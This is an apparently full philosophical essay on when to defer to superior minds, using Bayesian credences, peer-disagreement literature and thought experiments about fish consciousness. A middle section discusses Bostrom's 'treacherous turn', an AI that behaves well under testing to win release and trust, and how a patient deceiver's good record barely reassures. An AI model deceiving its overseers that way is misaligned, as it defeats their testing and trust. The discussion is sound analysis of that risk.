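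When the principles conflict, he says, we have two beliefs of different kinds, a "perception" and an "opinion". If his peers reject his theory, he will perceive that he is probably wrong but keep his opinion until someone shows him how he is wrong.

A simpler account would be that he has one credence, perhaps 0.5, and has chosen to work on a theory that may be false. Everett objects that people can't easily defend a theory for decades, against ridicule or persecution, without believing it. Everett may be right, but this is a practical reason for confidence, like the one Briggs allowed the small-town scientist, and it doesn't make the theory more likely to be true.

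His demand to be shown how he is wrong is still sensible. Someone who drops a belief only because others reject it doesn't learn what was wrong with it, so she can't tell which of her other beliefs have the same fault.

### A physicist in 1850

Suppose a physicist in 1850 learns, from a source he has good reason to trust, that later physicists will reject absolute simultaneity, the idea that whether two distant events happen at the same time doesn't depend on who is observing them. He learns nothing about what will replace it.

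We know what he doesn't. In Einstein's theory, observers who are moving relative to each other can disagree about whether two distant events are simultaneous. Suppose two events happen at the same time, according to someone standing beside a straight railway line, at points a distance L apart along it. A passenger moving along the line at speed v, who allows correctly for the time that light takes to reach her, will find that they happen at slightly different times. At ordinary speeds the difference is very nearly

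vL/c²

where c is the speed of light. For events 1,000 km apart and a train moving at 30 metres per second, this is

30 × 1,000,000 / (300,000,000)² ≈ 0.33 nanoseconds

A nanosecond is a billionth of a second, and light travels about 10 cm in 0.33 of one.

The physicist can't work this out, but he can set a limit. Suppose nobody has ever found that motion makes distant clocks disagree by as much as a second. Later physicists will have to accept that too, whatever they think about time. So the railways can keep their timetables, and a court can accept that a man who was in London at noon wasn't in Edinburgh at noon. If the physicist says that two trains left at the same time, he can restate this as a claim about what the station clocks showed, and nothing he has learned casts doubt on that claim.

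The physicist has more reason to doubt arguments that need simultaneity to be exact, or that extend it far beyond anything he has tested. One example is the argument that there must be a single fact about what is happening at this moment on the star 61 Cygni, even if nobody will know it for years. The astronomer Friedrich Bessel had measured the distance to this star in 1838, and it is about 11 light years away. At that distance, an observer moving straight towards the star at about 30 km per second, the speed of the Earth in its orbit, would disagree by about ten hours with an observer at rest relative to the Sun about which moment on the star is happening now. The physicist should also give much less weight to philosophical arguments that only the present exists and that it is the same present everywhere.

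Other arguments rely on simultaneity less obviously. Newton's law of gravity uses the distance between two bodies at a single moment, so the physicist should be less sure that the law is exactly right, although its predictions for the planets are as good as before. Even the length of a moving train is the distance between its two ends at the same moment. He can still measure trains, but he has less reason to think that everyone must get exactly the same length.

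He should therefore stop believing that simultaneity is absolute, as long as he trusts the source and expects later physicists to be right. But he can't yet replace the concept. Perhaps simultaneity depends on how the observer is moving, or on where she is, or perhaps later physicists don't apply the idea to distant events at all. Even if he guessed that it depended on motion, and that the speed of light had something to do with it, he couldn't tell which formula was right:

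| A formula he might guess | Difference for the train, in seconds |
|---|---|
| L/c | 0.0033 |
| vL/c² | 0.00000000033 |
| v²L/c³ | 0.000000000000000033 |

All three are far below a second, so they fit everything he has observed. He is in the detective's position after she has cleared the gardener. He also has no rival theory to give the fair hearing that Levi describes. Einstein supplied one in 1905 by saying how to set distant clocks with light signals and working out what follows if light has the same speed for every observer.

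### What can you do with doubt alone?

The physicist already has good reason to investigate. He could start by asking how anyone knows that two distant clocks agree. If he sends a signal from one to the other, he has to allow for the time it takes to arrive. But to time a signal going one way, he needs clocks at both ends that already agree. He could notice this circularity in 1850 without any new experiment, and it would show him that he had never tested one of his assumptions about distant clocks.

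Someone can investigate a belief without first suspending judgement about it. If lack of sleep raises the chance that a doctor's diagnosis is wrong from 1% to 5%, she should still believe it. But checking it may be well worth ten minutes, since a mistake could kill the patient.

Doubt is also a reason to be careful about irreversible acts. Suppose an observatory plans to convert all its records to a single standard time and burn the originals. The physicist should object, since keeping the originals takes only some shelf space. They show which clock each observer used, where it was and how it was set, and later physicists may need this information to reinterpret the results.

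Doubt is less helpful when waiting could do serious harm. In one of Christensen's examples, two doctors have studied the same dangerously ill patient. One is 65% confident in the first of two possible explanations, and the other is 35% confident in it. The treatment that suits the first explanation is excruciatingly painful. If the first doctor thinks her colleague's judgement is as good as her own, she can't justify so much pain by her own 65% confidence alone. She may be able to order another test, but if the patient would die before the result arrived, she would have to choose a treatment while still in doubt.

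The woman has reason to be similarly careful. If her government planned to wipe out a species of fish because its scientists had concluded that the fish weren't conscious, her doubts about the concept of consciousness would be a reason to oppose the plan. Nobody could bring the fish back if later scientists divided consciousness into two things and found that the fish had one of them.

She should also rely less on the concept the less a case resembles those in which people have tested it. Doctors can test whether a friend who fainted is conscious again, but she has less evidence about whether a fish is conscious. She needn't assume that there is an answer to whether an ant colony as a whole is conscious.

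## What if a more capable mind actually tells you that you are wrong?

Suppose one of Carlsmith's minds studies fish for a century and then tells the woman she is wrong to think they are conscious. She no longer has to predict its conclusion, but she still has to decide how to respond.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that we should defer to a superintelligence's opinion whenever feasible, because its beliefs are probably more likely than ours to be true on most topics. He calls this the principle of epistemic deference, and defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. He applies the principle to the question of which goals people should give such a machine. Our own ideas about what is good may be deeply flawed, so we could let the superintelligence help find better ones.

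Bostrom's reason concerns what the superintelligence believes, but the woman has only heard what it says. The principle also doesn't cover what she should do with her own evidence about fish after hearing the verdict.

### Should its opinion replace your reasons?

Linda Zagzebski thinks that an authority's belief should replace your other reasons, not just be added to them. She adapted this idea from Joseph Raz's work on political authority. If you stop at a red light because the law requires it, you still know that you are in a hurry, but you don't weigh that against the law. Zagzebski would have you treat someone's beliefs this way if you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working things out yourself.

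Raz supported this with an argument about track records. Suppose you get a certain kind of yes-or-no question right 80% of the time, and an authority gets them right 95% of the time, independently of you. You will disagree on 23 of every 100 questions, and the authority will be right on 19 of those. If you always follow the authority, you will be right 95% of the time. If you keep your own answer in a quarter of the disagreements, and are no better than chance at choosing which ones, you will be right only about 91% of the time.

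Zagzebski also describes an experiment in which rats did better than people. A light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise, and the subjects have to predict the next flash. People tend to guess green about 75% of the time, which would make them right 62.5% of the time. Rats always choose green, so they are right 75% of the time.

But Lackey argues in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* that people could copy the rats without setting their own reasons aside, by treating the authority's opinion as evidence so strong that it always outweighs everything else. They could do better by following the authority except when they know it is wrong. If the authority gets five answers in every hundred wrong and they spot one of those mistakes, they will be right 96% of the time, but they can only spot it by using what they already know.

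Zagzebski accepts that an authority can lose its status by saying something outrageous. If your doctor tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of your life, you can trust the doctor less than you trust your own belief that this is too many. Lackey replies that you are then comparing the doctor's advice with your other evidence, which Zagzebski's view was supposed to rule out. The same problem arises when two authorities contradict each other.

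Weighing is risky too. Suppose a man knows that he is bad at noticing sexism and that his colleague is very good at it. If he weighs her opinion against his own impressions, his bias may also affect the weighing. But he can allow for this by giving his impressions very little weight. When someone trusts an authority completely and knows nothing relevant that the authority doesn't, weighing and replacing both lead to the credence that Elga's expert rule gives.

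The objections to replacing become stronger when the authority is an AI system, as Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues. A human expert who is out of her depth may hesitate or contradict herself, but an AI system may show no such signs. Because it is usually right, users may also assume that it has already considered whatever they know. Lange thinks they should treat its output as one reason among others. They should normally defer to a system that has proved reliable in its field, but hold back in four situations:

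- The question lies outside the field in which people have tested the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making mistakes.
- Another authority that is about as reliable disagrees with it.
- The user knows something relevant that the system has plausibly not considered.

The last of these will rarely help the woman, except in disagreements about her own life, such as what she had for breakfast. The first matters much more. Doctors can test a system that reads X-rays by finding out later which patients were ill, but nobody has a list of correct answers about which animals are conscious.

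Some philosophers recommend heeding a superintelligence instead of deferring to it. You would work out your own answer first, compare it with the superintelligence's, try to understand the difference, and follow its advice where it clearly has the advantage. They argue mainly that using our judgement is part of living well, and that we lose that judgement without practice. This is a good reason to keep thinking, but it doesn't make your answer more likely to be true. Heeding can still improve accuracy in one way, because someone who has tried to answer a question herself is more likely to notice if the superintelligence has answered a different one.

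### Ability and honesty

The woman can weigh the verdict with Bayes's rule. Suppose her credence that fish are conscious is 0.90, and the mind gets such questions right 95% of the time, whichever answer is true. When it tells her that her belief is false, her credence should become

(0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95)

which is about 0.32. She should now think that fish are probably not conscious, though she shouldn't be very sure.

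Now suppose there is an even chance that the mind would have told her she was wrong whatever the truth. Perhaps somebody built it to contradict people, or perhaps it wants her to stop campaigning against fishing. Otherwise it answers honestly, as before. If she is right about fish, the probability that it says "wrong" is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.525. If she is mistaken, it is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95, or 0.975. Her credence should then be

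(0.90 × 0.525) / (0.90 × 0.525 + 0.10 × 0.975)

which is about 0.83.

| Chance that it would say "wrong" whatever the truth | Her credence if it is otherwise right 95% of the time | Her credence if it otherwise never makes a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 0 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| 1 in 4 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

If she fully trusts the mind's honesty, it matters a lot whether the mind is right 95% of the time or always. But if there is an even chance that it would say "wrong" whatever the truth, going from 95% to perfect accuracy lowers her credence by only about 0.01, because she can't learn much about fish from an answer the mind might have given anyway, however intelligent it is.

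Hearing "wrong" also gives her reason to trust the mind less. The chance that it would have said so whether or not it was true rises from 50% to about 88%, because an honest mind would probably have agreed with her. This is a correct use of Bayes's rule, but it could become a bad habit, because someone who is nearly certain of everything she believes will decide that every mind that contradicts her is dishonest.

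So the woman needs evidence about the mind's honesty that doesn't come from this dispute. She could tell one copy of the mind that fish are conscious and another that they are not. If both say "wrong", the mind may be contradicting everything she says, or it may think the question is badly formed. To find out which, she could also make claims that she already knows are true, such as that trout have gills.

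Even an honest and brilliant mind may be bad at one kind of question. A mind that gets 98% of 1,000 questions right could still get all 20 questions about consciousness wrong. If it is right about consciousness only 60% of the time, its honest rejection should lower the woman's credence from 0.90 to about 0.86. Bostrom allows for such weak spots when he limits his claim to "most topics", but she has to find out whether consciousness is one of them.

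### When you can contradict your superiors

You can sometimes keep a belief even though someone clearly better placed than you rejects it. Frances (2012), in *Discovering Disagreeing Epistemic Peers and Superiors*, describes a test in which 200 people quickly add up a list of two-digit numbers. You get 540, and so do 191 others. Then you learn that a friend, who is much better at arithmetic than the rest of you, got 530 and is sticking to it even though he knows what everyone else got. Frances thinks you can reasonably stay about as confident as you were. Your friend is unlikely to have made a mistake in such a simple sum, but it is far less likely that 192 people all did.

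He suggests a general principle that you should suspend judgement, or at least become much less confident, only if the disagreement gives you new evidence that is as forceful as the evidence you already have and strongly suggests you have gone wrong. You may have reasoned badly, missed or underrated strong evidence, or started from a faulty assumption.

The second condition depends on what you already know. If you have seen 400,000 swans, all of them white, another 1,000 white swans will barely change your confidence that all swans are white, though they would be strong evidence for a beginner. Similarly, if a clever butler frames you for murder, the prosecutor may have a strong case, but you know that you didn't do it.

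Frances makes an exception for a vastly superior dissenter. If your friend were the greatest mathematician of all time and everyone else were dim, or if your friend were God, you might have to reconsider. The minds Carlsmith describes seem closer to these cases than to a friend who is good at arithmetic.

The woman also can't count the people who agree with her as if each had reached that view independently. The physicists of 1850 all took absolute simultaneity for granted, so their agreement was weak evidence for it. Most people who think about fish and consciousness likewise rely on a few ideas that they learned from each other. A mind that didn't learn those ideas from us could be right even if we all disagreed with it.

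Frances is less sure what to do about starting points. He imagines three jurors who have seen the same evidence and reasoned equally well. Two are very keen to avoid mistakes and want to acquit. The third cares more about finding truths and wants to convict. One of the cautious jurors is her superior, but it isn't clear that the third should become more cautious, or that she could. The mind might differ from the woman in the same way. It might accept everything she says about how fish behave but want stronger evidence before it calls any animal conscious. She should then take its verdict to mean that her belief is unsupported, not that fish aren't conscious.

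### Reasons you couldn't understand

The woman can guess some reasons a mind might lie to her, such as wanting her to stop campaigning. A far more capable mind might also have reasons she couldn't understand. Philosophers of religion have discussed a similar problem.

In 1979 William Rowe gave the example of a fawn trapped in a forest fire. We can see nothing that would justify God in allowing its suffering. Rowe argued that there are many such cases, that some of this suffering probably has no justification, and therefore that God probably doesn't exist. Sceptical theists reply that God may have good reasons beyond our grasp. Stephen Wykstra suggested that God's wisdom exceeds ours roughly as much as an adult's exceeds that of a one-month-old baby, who can understand very little of what her mother is doing.

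This reply may prove too much, as Wielenberg (2010) argued in *Sceptical theism and divine lies*. As Law (2014) explains the argument, if we can't conclude that God has no good reason for some evil just because we can't think of one, then we also can't conclude that God has no good reason to lie to us just because we can't think of one. It is then hard to see how believers could know something just because God had told them.

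Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* argues that the same pattern appears in Bostrom's book. Bostrom argues that we can't safely release a new AI just because it has behaved well through long, repeated testing in a closed environment. A hostile AI would realise that good behaviour would get it released, and would behave well until it was strong enough to do what it wanted. He calls this change in behaviour a treacherous turn. Bostrom therefore says we can't infer that an AI is benevolent from the fact that it seems benevolent, just as sceptical theists say we can't infer that an evil is pointless from the fact that it seems pointless. Both arguments rely on the difference between our minds and a far superior one.

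In 2015, Danaher saw two opposite lessons in this and didn't choose between them. One is that Bostrom has gone too far. His argument resembles David Hume's point that past sunrises don't prove that the sun will rise tomorrow, and it would give us reason to suspect that a self-driving car was hiding great intelligence. The other is that Bostrom is right, in which case we should be even more worried than he is and stop developing AI.

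The comparison with Hume seems weak. We know of no reason why the sun would stop rising once we relied on it, but a deceiver has an obvious reason to behave well until people trust it.

Danaher writes about an AI's behavior, but the problem extends to what a mind says. Suppose the woman thinks there is a 10% chance that the mind is a deceiver. She asks it 1,000 questions whose answers she can check, and it gets them all right. This is excellent evidence of its ability. But if a deceiver would certainly have given the same answers to win her trust, the chance that it is a deceiver is still 10%. If half of all deceivers would have told at least one lie by now, the chance falls to about 5%. So the more patient a deceiver would be, the less a good record should reassure her.

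She still needs some reason to think that deception is likely. The mind may have reasons she can't imagine for lying, but also for telling the truth. She can't infer how likely a lie is from the mere possibility of one, just as she couldn't get evidence against her belief by inventing a mind that rejected it.

Wielenberg has since changed his own argument in this direction. In *Opaque Theism and Divine Testimony* (2025), he finds it plausible that the modest claims sceptical theists need don't undermine trust in what God says. He thinks the threat to that trust comes from two things together. The vast amount of evil that we can't explain suggests that we rarely understand why God acts, and Christian scripture, as he reads it, shows God deceiving people about the future. One of his examples is that Jesus told his disciples that their generation would live to see the final judgement, though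 many Christians interpret that passage differently.

The woman should therefore ask whether the mind has deceived anyone before, and how often it does things nobody can explain. Knowing that it means well isn't enough. Wielenberg points out that a baby might understand that her parent wants her to be healthy but not why the parent makes her get a painful vaccination. A kind mind might likewise think a false belief about fish would be good for the woman.

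She has one advantage over Wielenberg's believers, which is that she can compare what the mind says with things it doesn't control. Danaher notes that a superintelligence, unlike God, didn't create everything that exists. He thinks this could make us more suspicious, because most of what we observe tells us nothing about the superintelligence's intentions.

### Checking a verdict you can't follow

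Suppose she asks the mind why she is wrong, and it gives her a 40-volume explanation that no human can follow. She can still lower her credence, because the calculation that gave 0.32 didn't require her to know the mind's reasons.

But she can do only so much with an opinion she can't explain. In one of Lackey's examples, a colleague reviews a patient's tests on a cancer specialist's day off and has time to tell the specialist only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer. The specialist may then know what is wrong with her patient, but Lackey thinks she shouldn't flatly tell him so as an expert, because she couldn't answer his questions. Likewise, if the woman advises her government about fish, she should report that the mind disagrees with her rather than present its view as her own finding.

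She should also make sure she knows what the mind meant. Her credence should fall to 0.32 only if it meant that fish aren't conscious, not if it meant that her evidence is weak or her question is a bad one. She can ask it, and she can understand the answer even if she can't understand the reasons for it.

She can also check some of what the mind says, although she has to use her own judgement. Predictions are the easiest to check. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) mentions a washing machine that predicts when it will finish. Its owner can compare the prediction with a clock and decide how far to trust it next time. Similarly, the mind could predict how injured fish will behave in an experiment nobody has tried. If it is right when other theories are wrong, she has good reason to trust it about fish behaviour. She has less reason to trust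 it about consciousness, because she can't check afterwards whether a fish was conscious. Lackey quotes Sarah McGrath making a similar point about morality. McGrath says that experts are easiest to identify when we have an uncontroversial, independent check, and that in morality we have none.

Some proofs are better than predictions because you can check them without trusting whoever produced them. Even if you couldn't have found the factors of 8,051, you can multiply 83 by 97 to check them. But a proof only shows what follows from its premises. The mind couldn't prove to the woman that fish aren't conscious unless she accepted some premise about what consciousness requires. It might be able to prove that two of her beliefs contradict each other. She would then have to give up at least one, even if she thought the mind was a liar.

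The mind could also try to explain part of its case in her terms. Lackey thinks we should treat experts as advisers whose opinions we weigh, as jurors do with expert witnesses. Even if we can't tell which of two experts is more reliable, we can tell which one explains things more clearly and listens better to our concerns. These signs are less helpful with a far more capable mind, which could probably explain something false clearly and patiently.

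Many present AI systems write out a series of steps before they answer, but Lack and colleagues point out that these steps may not reflect how the system reached its answer. They also cite evidence that people may trust an AI system more simply because it offers an explanation, even one with random content.

An explanation can contain a good argument, however the mind reached its conclusion. Suppose the mind describes a simple robot that stops collecting fuel when it is damaged and starts again when somebody blocks the signal from the damaged part. The woman is sure that the robot feels nothing, yet it behaves much like the injured fish that start eating again after a painkiller. She can judge for herself how much this weakens her argument. If it does, she should become less confident, and stay less confident even if she later discovers that the mind was trying to deceive her. But she should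 ask someone else to look for differences between the robot and the fish, since a mind that wanted to mislead her could have chosen a true example and left out whatever supports her view.

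## Can you judge any of this except by your own standards?

The woman was relying on her own judgement before the mind told her anything about fish. She had to decide that it was more capable than she was, which she did because it made few mistakes on questions she could check. Somebody else might have preferred a mind that never changed its opinions. She also had to decide what counted as evidence of the mind's verdict, since a message on a screen could come from a prankster. Then she used Bayes's rule to decide how far to follow the verdict. An adviser could help her with any of these decisions, but she would have to use her own judgement to choose one.

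Her own judgement matters even more when the people she looks up to disagree. In *Elga on Disagreement*, McGlynn (2007) says he has thought hard about vagueness, which concerns words like "heap" that have no obvious boundary. He considers the philosophers Crispin Wright and Timothy Williamson his superiors on it, but they disagree with each other. He worries that he must suspend judgement because he is in no position to rank one above the other. A reader replied that even great philosophers sometimes draw conclusions that don't follow, so McGlynn could still compare their arguments. But he would then be using his own judgement to assess people who judge better than he does.

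### Ann and Beth

Elga defends the Equal Weight View against the complaint that it would make us suspend judgement about everything our clever friends dispute. He imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, at opposite ends of the political spectrum. Ann thinks abortion is morally permissible and Beth thinks it isn't.

Ann and Beth disagree about abortion. Ann may admit that Beth is intelligent, honest and well informed, but she thinks Beth is wrong about most of the related questions they have discussed, such as whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and whether rights are central to ethics. So even if Ann ignores her own reasoning about abortion, she expects Beth to be wrong about that too, and she doesn't count Beth as a peer. Beth can say the same about Ann. If they disagreed about 5,243,324 × 922 instead, each could check the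 other's record in arithmetic without having any opinion about the answer.

Elga adds that if Ann thinks Beth is wrong often enough about related questions, Beth's disagreement should make Ann more confident. Suppose Ann's credence that abortion is permissible is 0.6, and she thinks Beth gets 80% of such questions wrong. When Beth says it isn't permissible, Ann's credence should become

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2)

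which is about 0.86. Beth could do the same calculation about Ann, and they would both leave the conversation more certain than they were before.

The woman could treat the mind as Ann treats Beth. She might ask it about insects, infants and people under anaesthetic, mark each answer against her own opinions, and conclude that it is hopeless on consciousness. But by this test, a mind that was right about everything she gets wrong would look incompetent to her.

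### Setting the disputed reasoning aside

Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, proposes a principle called Independence. Under this principle, when you assess someone's belief about a claim to decide whether to change your own, you shouldn't rely on the reasoning behind your own belief. This rules out arguing that because the claim is true, anyone who denies it is wrong and can be ignored. Someone who knew nothing about a subject could use that argument to dismiss every expert who disagreed with them.

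In Christensen's standard example, you and a friend split a restaurant bill in your heads. You calculate that each share is $43, and she calculates $45. You have been right equally often in the past, so you should become much less confident of $43, and you can't dismiss her answer by pointing to an earlier step in your own calculation.

Independence does allow you to use facts about how you reasoned. Suppose you worked out the bill on paper, checked it with a calculator and got $43 every time, and your friend says she did the same and got $45 every time. Two careful people would hardly ever disagree like this, so something odd has probably happened. One of you may be drunk, joking or pressing buttons without paying attention. You can rule out most of these explanations for yourself but not for her, so you can stay fairly confident in your answer. You could have planned this response before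 you saw the bill, so it doesn't depend on the answer being $43.

The same reasoning can apply when someone disagrees with you repeatedly. Christensen imagines a world in which 99% of almanacs are right 98% of the time, and the other 1% come from a dreadful publisher and are right 1% of the time. You know that yours is a good one, and you compare it with a stranger's. If the entries answer yes-or-no questions and the almanacs' mistakes are independent, one disagreement lowers the chance that yours is right about that entry from 98% to about 60%. But if the two almanacs disagree about 17 entries in a row, the stranger's is almost certainly from the dreadful publisher, and you can trust yours again, even about the first entry.

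You can do this only because you trust your own almanac more than the stranger's. The woman may trust the mind more than herself. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that her thinking about consciousness is hopelessly wrong, and a 1% chance that the mind's is. If they disagree about 17 separate questions, she should think her own thinking is about five times as likely to be at fault as the mind's.

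Christensen also thinks Ann probably has something neutral to go on. Ann knows that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the main arguments, and none of this depends on who is right about abortion or souls.

### The man in the foil hat

Christensen imagines a dispute over nearly everything with a man in an aluminium foil hat, who tells you that most people are deluded. He says he saw Elvis in his breakfast waffle, and that Elvis told him only people in foil hats can think straight. You shouldn't worry much about his opinion. But he disputes your belief that you are sane, so Independence seems to stop you from relying on that belief when you assess him.

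Christensen replies that Independence covers only how you assess someone. You need a further principle to tell you when to change your belief, and he compares two:

- You should change your belief to the extent that neutral grounds fail to show that you are better placed than the other person.
- You should change your belief to the extent that neutral grounds give you good reason to think the other person is at least roughly as well placed as you are.

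The man in the hat could make you doubt almost everything under the first principle, because he leaves you no neutral grounds for thinking you are better placed than he is. He has hardly any effect under the second, because you have no neutral grounds for thinking well of him either. Christensen prefers the second, which fits Vavova's contrast between lacking support for a belief and having good reason to think it wrong. He also thinks you should move further towards the view of someone if you have good neutral reason to consider them your superior.

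This result is right for the man in the hat but awkward when applied to far more capable minds. The more of your thinking a mind rejects, the less common ground you have for judging it, and the less you need to worry about its disagreement. By the same reasoning, members of a cult could protect all their beliefs by disagreeing with outsiders about who is honest and what counts as evidence.

In practice, some common ground usually remains. Aristotle would disagree with a modern biologist about most of biology, but he could ask her to pick out the eggs in a large batch that would never hatch, and then wait. After she had been right about several batches, he would have good reason to listen to her about reproduction, even though he rejected nearly everything she said about it. If Davidson is right, any mind that understands the woman must also agree with most of her everyday beliefs, so they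 can test each other's predictions about what fish do, though they may have too little common ground to test each other's opinions about what fish feel.

### Checking your eyes with your eyes

When Aristotle counts the chicks, he has to trust his eyes and his memory of which eggs the biologist chose. The philosopher William Alston called an argument epistemically circular if it relies on a source of belief to show that the same source is reliable. Suppose you look at a wall, see that it is red, and note that your eyes were right. After doing this with a thousand walls, you conclude that you have excellent eyesight. None of your premises is that your eyes are reliable, so the argument isn't circular in the ordinary sense. But you would accept the premises only if you already trusted your eyes.

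Alston thought we can't give a good argument for the reliability of our senses without relying on them. He allowed that such an epistemically circular argument can still justify its conclusion if the source it relies on is in fact reliable. But a fortune-teller can also use her crystal ball to confirm everything she has seen in it, and she will be as satisfied with the result as we are when we use our senses to check our senses.

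Some circular tests are better than others. Looking at walls could never have shown that your eyes were unreliable, because you compared what you saw only with itself. But if you judge by eye that a table will fit through a door and then try to carry it through, you may find that you were wrong. Alston thought this kind of self-support has some value, and that it is reasonable to keep using our senses because we have no better alternative.

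The problem of the criterion is similar. We seem to need a good method to tell which beliefs are true, but we also seem to need some true beliefs to test which methods are good. Sextus used this problem against anyone who claimed to have a standard of truth. In the 20th century, Roderick Chisholm distinguished three responses. We can start with particular things we think we know and judge methods by them, start with a method and accept whatever it supports, or become sceptics. Chisholm chose the first, and admitted that this begged the question against the other two.

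The woman does something similar when she asks the mind whether trout have gills. If it said no, she would doubt the mind. But if it had already been right about 10,000 such things, she might reasonably look at a trout again. She can use her beliefs to judge the mind and also revise them because of what it says, without ever finding a starting point that everybody must accept.

### Trusting yourself

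In *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others* (2001), Richard Foley accepts that we have no guarantee that our faculties are reliable, but thinks it can be reasonable to trust them anyway. He argues that if you trust yourself, you should also trust other people to some extent, because you got many of your opinions from them and your faculties are much like theirs. He thinks your trust in someone's opinion normally lapses when you already hold a conflicting one, unless you have a special reason to think the other person is better placed to judge.

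The woman has such a reason, because the mind has a better record than she does. But Foley's argument from similarity supports trusting the mind less than it supports trusting her neighbours, because the mind didn't grow up among people and may think in a completely different way. Her trust in it therefore has to be based mainly on its record.

David Enoch argued in 2010 that you can't treat yourself as a "truthometer", an instrument for detecting truths, on a par with everybody else. If two equally good thermometers give different readings, you have no reason to prefer either. But you are also the person who reads the instruments. Suppose you and a friend are splitting a bill. You reach your answer of $43 each by thinking about the bill, not by observing that a device with your name on it displays "43". If your friend then says $45, Enoch thinks you may count this as some evidence that she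 is less reliable than you thought, because as far as you can tell she has just made a mistake. He still accepts that disagreement should often make you less confident.

Elga had already given an argument against favouring your own side. You and a friend judge who won each of a long series of horse races, and you think you are equally good at it. Whenever you disagree, you decide that there is a 70% chance you are right. After 100 disagreements, you will estimate that you were right about 70 times and your friend about 30, and you will conclude that you are the better judge. You would reach this conclusion without either of you being told who won any of the races, which is as bad as checking your eyes by looking at walls.

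Enoch is right that you always have to make the decision yourself, but you don't have to decide in your own favour. A tired driver uses her own judgement when she hands the car keys to a friend, and the woman can use hers to conclude that the mind's judgement is better.

In *The Last Word* (1997), Thomas Nagel argues that nobody can challenge reasoning as a whole without using it. To accept that our logic is only a product of our biology or culture, we would have to think that the evidence supports this claim and that the conclusion follows, so we would be relying on the reasoning we were supposed to give up. If the mind tells the woman that no human reasoning is any good, she could argue that the mind is usually right and therefore that her reasoning is worthless. But that argument is itself human reasoning, so if its conclusion were true, she would have no reason to accept it.

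A sceptic could reply that he is only borrowing our reasoning to show that it defeats itself. He might show that something is wrong with it, but we would need more reasoning to find out what. Nagel's argument doesn't protect any particular way of reasoning, so a far more capable mind could still convince us that we are bad at statistics. The argument is also compatible with his view that there are probably truths that people could never grasp.

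### Standards that turn against themselves

An astrologer can't assess her beliefs without using her own standards either, and this doesn't make astrology true. But her standards may let her discover that it is false. If she accepts that predictions should come true, she can count how many of hers do.

Our beliefs can lead us to reject them by our own human standards, and Bertrand Russell gave a famous example. We start by assuming that things are just as they look. We then do physics by looking at things, and conclude that they are very different from how they look. Russell thought the starting assumption was false, because if it were true it would lead us to a theory that contradicted it.

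Conciliationism may face a similar problem. In *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, Weatherson imagines Apollo, who has just adopted the Equal Weight View. Apollo and Telemachus are wondering whether an injured baseball player will play that evening. Apollo's credence is 0.7, which the evidence supports, and Telemachus's is 0.3. They are peers about baseball, so Apollo moves to 0.5.

Telemachus and another friend then tell Apollo that they reject the Equal Weight View. They hold the Right Reasons View, on which he should have stayed at 0.7. Apollo counts them as the peers of himself and the friend who converted him, so the opinions are evenly split, and the Equal Weight View requires him to give it a credence of only 0.5. If he is equally unsure which view is right, it seems that his credence about the player should be

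0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.6

But the Equal Weight View still requires 0.5. Apollo can't follow it about baseball and also follow it about philosophy.

In notes he added in 2011, Weatherson works out how confident Apollo could be in the view without this kind of conflict. Suppose Apollo finds the arguments for it completely convincing. If he ignored the disagreement, he would give the view a credence of 1, and if he gave his peers equal weight, he would give it 0.5. Let f be his credence that he should give them equal weight. His credence in the view should then be 0.5f + (1 − f). If he is equally confident of the view at every level, including disagreements about how to handle disagreements, then

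f = 0.5f + (1 − f)

and f is 2/3. Weatherson shows that Apollo can't do better than this at every level, and he thinks 2/3 is too low for belief. Apollo could escape by denying that his credences have to fit his opinions about what they should be. Weatherson himself doubts that they have to, but he thinks that most defenders of the Equal Weight View would find this hard to square with their reasons for holding it.

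Elga (2010), in *How to Disagree about How to Disagree*, accepts that the problem refutes views that tell us to move toward the opinions of those who disagree with us on every subject. He now recommends doing so on many subjects, but not on how to respond to disagreement. To show that this exception isn't arbitrary, he imagines that *Consumer Reports*, a magazine that rates products, rates itself the best consumer magazine for 28 years in a row. A reader complains that the editors are fair to toasters and cars but always put their own magazine first. The editors can reply that they have no choice, because they would contradict themselves if they recommended one toaster and also said that a magazine recommending a different toaster gives better advice.

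Blessenohl argues in *Self-Exempting Conciliationism is Arbitrary* that Elga's defence fails. The magazine example does seem to prove too little, because a rival magazine's editors could give the same reply even if the toasters they recommended were dangerous. The exception keeps Elga's view consistent, but it doesn't give readers a reason to adopt it.

Dixon, in *No Hope for Conciliationism*, thinks that conciliationism will probably never stop undermining itself and that we should abandon it. But self-undermining doesn't show that a view is false. Conciliationism could be the correct account of how to handle disagreement even if philosophers might disagree about it so evenly that nobody could reasonably believe it.

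### What if the superior mind tells you not to defer?

A rule of deferring to superior minds could run into the same difficulty. Suppose the woman's rule is to believe whatever the mind believes, and the mind believes that she shouldn't follow this rule. If she follows the rule, she has to believe that she shouldn't follow it.

Elga's solution looks worse here than for peers. The woman could defer to the mind about everything except when to defer. But if the mind is a better judge than she is of fish, morality and mathematics, it is probably also a better judge of when people should defer to it.

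She can avoid the problem if she concludes from evidence that she should defer, rather than starting with deference as a rule. Suppose the mind's verdict has lowered her credence that fish are conscious to 0.32, and the mind then tells her that it is right about consciousness only 60% of the time. If she believes this, her credence should go back up to about 0.86. This is no more paradoxical than following a doctor's advice to get a second opinion. It would be a problem only if she had resolved to follow the mind whatever she learned about it.

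She also has less to worry about than Apollo, whose friends have rejected his view. If several superior minds did reject deference, she would have to ask why. They might know that minds like theirs are often wrong about consciousness, or they might just think that people ought to work things out for themselves.

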